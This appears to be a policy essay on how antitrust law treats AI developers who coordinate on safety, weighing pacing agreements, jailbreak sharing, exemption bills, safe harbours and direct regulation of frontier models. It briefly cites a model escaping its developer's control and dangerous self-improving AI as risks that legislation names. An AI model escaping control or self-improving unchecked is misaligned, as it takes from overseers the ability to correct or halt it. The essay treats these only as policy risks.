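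There is much less reason to hide the rules themselves. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for advanced models in early August but declined to publish it. Parts of such a document might be sensitive, but developers can't show that officials have applied a standard unfairly if nobody outside the government knows what it is.

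Secrecy should also be temporary, because a jailbreak stops being useful once developers have blocked it. The regulator could set a date for releasing each withheld passage and require anyone who wants a longer delay to justify it to a judge. The delay might be weeks for an ordinary software flaw, but years for the weaknesses in cryptography that OpenAI and Anthropic found, because so many systems need replacing.

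## What are the alternatives to a power of disapproval?

Companies or politicians might capture a regulator with this power, so it is worth creating only if simpler measures would do worse. Congress could leave the law alone, press the antitrust agencies for guidance, write a safe harbour, exempt some agreements from antitrust law, or regulate AI developers directly so that they don't need to agree among themselves. It could also combine these options. Members of Congress have already drafted exemptions and direct rules.

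### Leaving the law as it is

Relying on present law requires no new agency that companies could capture. Judges decide on evidence that both sides can contest, and customers and states can sue even if federal officials favor an agreement.

Most of the specialists on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel wanted to keep the present law, with or without guidance. The Chamber quoted seven answers. Two rejected an exemption and did not ask for guidance, though one of them wanted the government to regulate AI models in advance. Four rejected an exemption but wanted guidance or thought it might help. The seventh would accept either guidance or an exemption, fearing "a slippery slope" if companies coordinated openly without one or the other. The sample is small, and because the answers are anonymous, readers can't check whether any of the specialists advise AI companies.

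One opponent of an exemption agreed that fear of lawsuits may discourage useful cooperation, but saw "little reason to clutter the law with bespoke exceptions". The larger problem is that antitrust law would probably block the useful delay and might not block the agreement to skip a safety test.

Supporters of the present law can reply that a careful company can slow down without an agreement with its rivals. Anthropic recently did so, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January 2027 to improve its security and the model's behaviour, and it will wait longer if the improvements fall short. It is also trying out a 14-day wait after it trains each record-setting model, before its researchers use that model to build a better one. Because Anthropic made these decisions without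 an agreement with its rivals, an antitrust plaintiff has no agreement to challenge.

That reply works for short delays. A company that stops for six weeks can probably catch up, but one that stops for a year may lose its customers and its best researchers to companies that kept going. Its pause also does nothing about the risks from those other companies.

### Guidance and fast answers

The Justice Department and the FTC could publish guidance without waiting for Congress, and could promise quick replies to companies that ask about a particular plan, as they did during the pandemic, when they replied within seven days. One member of the Chamber's panel preferred guidance to a statute because officials can amend or withdraw it when the technology changes, and because it is less exposed to party politics.

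Guidance formally limits only what the agencies choose to challenge, but judges may also find it persuasive when a customer or a state sues, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out. However, the agencies can only interpret exemptions that Congress has passed, as the FTC did in January 2025 for workers who organise together, and Congress has passed none for a joint slowdown.

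Assurances that officials can easily withdraw are also hard to rely on. Officials withdrew the 2000 guidelines in 2024, after companies had followed them, and another member of the panel, who favoured review letters, wished for more confidence in today's agencies. This is a serious problem for a one-year pacing agreement, because the companies could lose the agencies' support halfway through and face triple damages. Losing that support would matter little for an exchange of jailbreaks, which a court would probably uphold anyway.

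Guidance would do nothing about the skipped test. Officials can tell companies which agreements they won't challenge, but guidance can't outlaw a harmful agreement that existing law allows.

### A safe harbour in statute

A statute could go further and require courts to treat agreements within published limits as lawful. Felstead, of the Center for Law & AI Risk, has made a similar proposal, to extend the research act to some pauses. He recalls that the act's supporters argued in the 1980s that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology, and he thinks similar threats now hold back safety work.

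Congress might, for example, protect a pause if a model had failed a published test, an independent evaluator had confirmed the result, the companies had not discussed prices, and the pause ended within three months. Lawyers could check a plan against that list in an afternoon. The companies would not need approval, so they would not have to wait for a decision, and there would be no official to lobby.

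But companies can meet every item on such a list and still do harm. The delay that leaves society 70 worse off could meet them all, because the model might really have failed the test and the companies might really stop for only three months. Customers would still wait for a negligible gain in safety. A short time limit keeps the damage from a single pause small, but companies could use the same protection again for the next model and the one after that, so the law would also need to limit repeats.

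### An exemption

Members of Congress have written three versions of an antitrust exemption for AI developers. Representative Bob Latta offered the first in June, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks submitted a similar amendment to the annual defence bill on July 13. Its text appears after an unrelated resolution in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026). Ten days later, the two senators introduced a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill.

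The case for an exemption is strongest when no single company can see the whole attack. Anthropic found roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office. If the same people also used OpenAI's and Google's models, the three companies would find them sooner by comparing records.

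*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists supporters of the bill including Google, the safety group Encode AI, a scholar at the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Gail Slater, the former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division. Slater accepted that sharing information between rivals can harm competition but thought the bill kept that danger small. Her support shows that antitrust specialists are less united against an exemption than the Chamber's panel suggests.

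The opponents mostly have in mind a broader exemption that would cover a general slowdown. Ferguson said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an exemption together. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) also opposes an exemption, and its subtitle calls the companies' request "a ruse". But the article accepts that developers will hold safety talks and discusses how to structure them.

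Banks's office describes the bill as narrow. That is accurate for information sharing, but the bill also covers joint delays, and its wording on those grew broader between June and late July. The two amendments protect companies that exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) expressly lets them "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The risks it lists include AI that improves itself in dangerous ways, which was Amodei's main worry in September. The imagined one-year pacing agreement might therefore qualify.

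This makes the bill the nearest thing to a review of agreements that Congress has in front of it. It falls a long way short of advance vetting:

- The companies must describe the risk and the planned restriction to the Justice Department in writing before they start. They don't have to wait for an answer, so they could begin the same day.
- The public cannot see the notice, even through a freedom of information request. Customers and rivals may not know there is anything to object to.
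- The attorney general can ask a court to stop the agreement, and the companies lose their protection if they can't prove their purpose or if the agreement would probably increase the listed risks overall.

The last provision is valuable because it would let a court consider whether a well-meant delay had made the public less safe, for instance by letting a careless developer take the lead. But the court could still stop only conduct that breaks antitrust law. An agreement to drop a test that customers ignore might not break antitrust law, in which case the attorney general still could not stop it.

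The bill also gives little weight to customers. Suppose the developers prove that they made the useless delay only to reduce risk. The delay reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points, so the attorney general cannot show an increase. The agreement would stand, although customers lose 150 for a benefit of 30. The companies' own gain of 50 might make that purpose harder to prove, but they could say the gain was incidental.

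Latta's version gave officials more power. Companies would lose their protection if the Justice Department or the FTC determined that they were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". This is close to a power of disapproval, and a rather dangerous one. The wording is vague and the amendment sets no deadline or procedure for the decision, so an administration that disliked a company could expose it to lawsuits with a short letter.

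In 2006 Congress passed a more carefully supervised exemption for companies that work together on vaccines and other protection against epidemics and attacks. The U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination* required the health secretary to chair the companies' meetings, which the attorney general and the FTC chair could attend. The companies then submitted their written agreement, and the attorney general could grant the exemption, refuse it or propose changes, normally within 15 business days. Congress also gave the law an expiry date and asked for regular reports on how companies used the exemption. An AI exemption on this model would include a disapproval power, so Congress doesn't have to choose between the two.

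### Regulating the developers directly

If a law required every frontier developer to run the safety test, an agreement to skip it would be pointless. If an agency could order a company to fix a dangerous model before selling it, the companies would not need to arrange the delay themselves. Direct rules like these also bind developers who would never sign an agreement, so they are the best way to address the fear of falling behind.

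Amodei has moved in this direction. In June he called for an agency that could block or withdraw models, and compared it to the one that certifies aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. In September he also wanted a waiver so that companies could talk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News describes:

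1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. A government body, or a third party it has authorised, tests and audits the models. Officials can stop a model's training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
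5. Models that reach a given level of capability must meet matching safety standards, or officials can stop their training or use.

The fourth principle would achieve through law much of what a pacing agreement would achieve. All five principles apply to companies and their models, but none would let officials review agreements between the companies.

The same is true of the draft bill that Anthropic gave to lawmakers and Politico published in October. It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of a disaster. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a disaster means more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

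Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer and its users, but the draft did not mention the harm from letting the model go ahead. The exemption bill has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out the loss to customers. Anthropic has promised to revise the part of its draft that overrides state laws, and Amodei argued in his November essay that states should remain free to be stricter in most areas.

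*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December, compares three bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. In Transformer's account, all three regulate developers and their models.

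| Proposal | Can officials review an agreement between developers? | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| House amendment, June 2026 | Yes, if it concerns a joint delay | Withdraw the companies' protection, or ask a court to stop them |
| Senate amendment, July 2026 | They get notice of a joint delay | Use the notice to decide whether to investigate |
| Exemption bill, July 2026 | Yes, but they have no power to approve or refuse it | Ask a court to stop it if it breaks antitrust law |
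| Anthropic's draft | No, only single models | Ask a court to halt a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Apparently not | Block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Apparently not | Refuse approval for a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Apparently not | Block a model, or limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's five principles | No | Halt a model's training or use, or extend a waiting period |

Direct rules can fail too. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" if they have no standards to meet. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. These problems are good reasons to write the rules carefully, but they give little reason to prefer private agreements, since companies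 could hire an undemanding auditor under those as well.

Timing is a more serious objection. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), senators were discussing in September requiring developers to take reasonable care, with government auditors checking that they did, but Trump suggested he would not sign new rules. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed at once, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and companies will go on making agreements in the meantime.

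### What direct rules would miss

Binding emission limits did not prevent the German carmakers' cartel, because the carmakers agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust beyond what the law required. AI developers could make a similar agreement under any of these bills. If the law required a safety test, they could agree not to run a better one, and every model would still pass the required test.

Direct rules also have to define who must follow them, and companies can sometimes avoid meeting the definition by cooperating. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft covers a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Two companies that each earned $300 million from AI and spent $700 million on AI research could together train a model as powerful as the leaders', but neither would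 be covered unless the law added their figures together. Good drafting could close this gap, though companies would look for others.

Exclusive access is harder to deal with, because it can do harm even when the model has no flaws. Suppose a developer promises one browser maker that no competitor will get its best security model for three years. The model could pass every safety test, and people whose browsers stayed easy to attack would still be harmed. A rival could bring an antitrust case, but the case might take most of the three years. A regulator with disapproval power could shorten the exclusive period to a few months.

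Developers make some agreements before any rule exists because nobody foresaw the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic had to decide within weeks what to do about their cryptography findings, and no statute could have specified how much they should publish.

A disapproval power wouldn't uncover secret agreements either. In Europe, companies rarely notified regulators of the worst agreements. A duty to file would still help a little, because prosecutors could punish companies for concealing an agreement without proving how much harm it did. If Congress puts evaluators inside the companies, it could also require the evaluators to report any agreement with a rival that they find.

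This table applies the options to the three earlier agreements. It assumes that the disapproval power uses the net-benefit test and, optimistically, that each measure works as intended.

| Option | Skip a test (society −200) | Useful delay (society +50) | Useless delay (society −70) | Private antitrust suits over a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present law | Stands, unless customers care about the test | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Continue |
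| Guidance | As under present law | Agencies may tolerate it | Agencies may challenge it | Continue |
| Safe harbour for pauses | As under present law | Stands if it fits the limits | Stands if it fits the limits | Fail if the delay fits the limits |
| Exemption bill | As under present law | Stands if the companies prove their purpose | Stands if the companies prove their purpose | Fail if the companies prove their purpose |
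| Direct rules | The law requires the test | An agency can order the delay | No order; present law applies | Fail if the companies are obeying an order |
| Disapproval power | Blocked | Stands, if companies propose it | Blocked | Continue, unless the law protects approved agreements |

Direct rules are the best option for the most dangerous conduct because they require testing and can bring about a useful delay even if no company wants it, while a disapproval power can only judge what companies propose. If Congress passed good direct rules, the power could be limited to agreements that cap a precaution, restrict who gets a protective model, or commit companies to a joint project that would be hard to undo. If Congress passed nothing else, the power would have to cover far more, and it would do some of this badly.

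### Permission in one country

An American approval would settle an agreement's legality only under American law. EU competition law applies to an agreement made in California if the companies carry it out in Europe, or if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects there. British law likewise covers agreements that companies carry out in Britain. A US statute could protect an approved slowdown from suits in American courts, including those under state antitrust law, but a customer could still claim damages in London or Amsterdam.

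American courts treat foreign permission in the same way. In a 1993 Supreme Court case, London reinsurers argued that British law allowed what they had done. The Court let the claims against them go ahead because British law didn't *require* the conduct, so the reinsurers could have obeyed both countries' laws. This gives direct regulation another advantage, because a developer that slows down under orders from a US law would have a better argument abroad than one that slows down with a US official's permission, though a foreign court might reject both arguments.

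Companies can sometimes set different release dates for different countries, but they can't train the same model at a different speed for each one. A pacing agreement therefore needs every important authority to tolerate it. If the United States, the EU, Britain and China each wrongly refused 10% of good agreements, and their mistakes were unrelated, about a third of good agreements would fail somewhere. Authorities could reduce these failures by sharing evidence, with the companies' consent, and by deciding at the same time. They would still sometimes disagree, as the American and Chinese authorities did over the P3 shipping network.

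China could matter more as the home of developers outside the agreement than as a regulator. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that any practical plan to pace AI needs a policy on China. The two main proposals it describes are to slow Chinese development, for example through chip controls, or to make a deal. Amodei's September essay included both. The exemption bill would help only with the first, since the risks it would let American companies work together against include China stealing AI or developing it dangerously.

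A power over private agreements would not apply to a deal with China, because that would be an agreement between governments. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with rules at home, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. Starting at home is quicker, and American developers' lead gives them some room to slow down. That room is limited, and a regulator reviewing a pacing agreement would need a current estimate of it. If four American companies delayed models with a dangerous ability for a year, and a Chinese developer were three months from releasing a model with the same ability, the companies' customers would wait the full year but the delay would protect the public for about three months.
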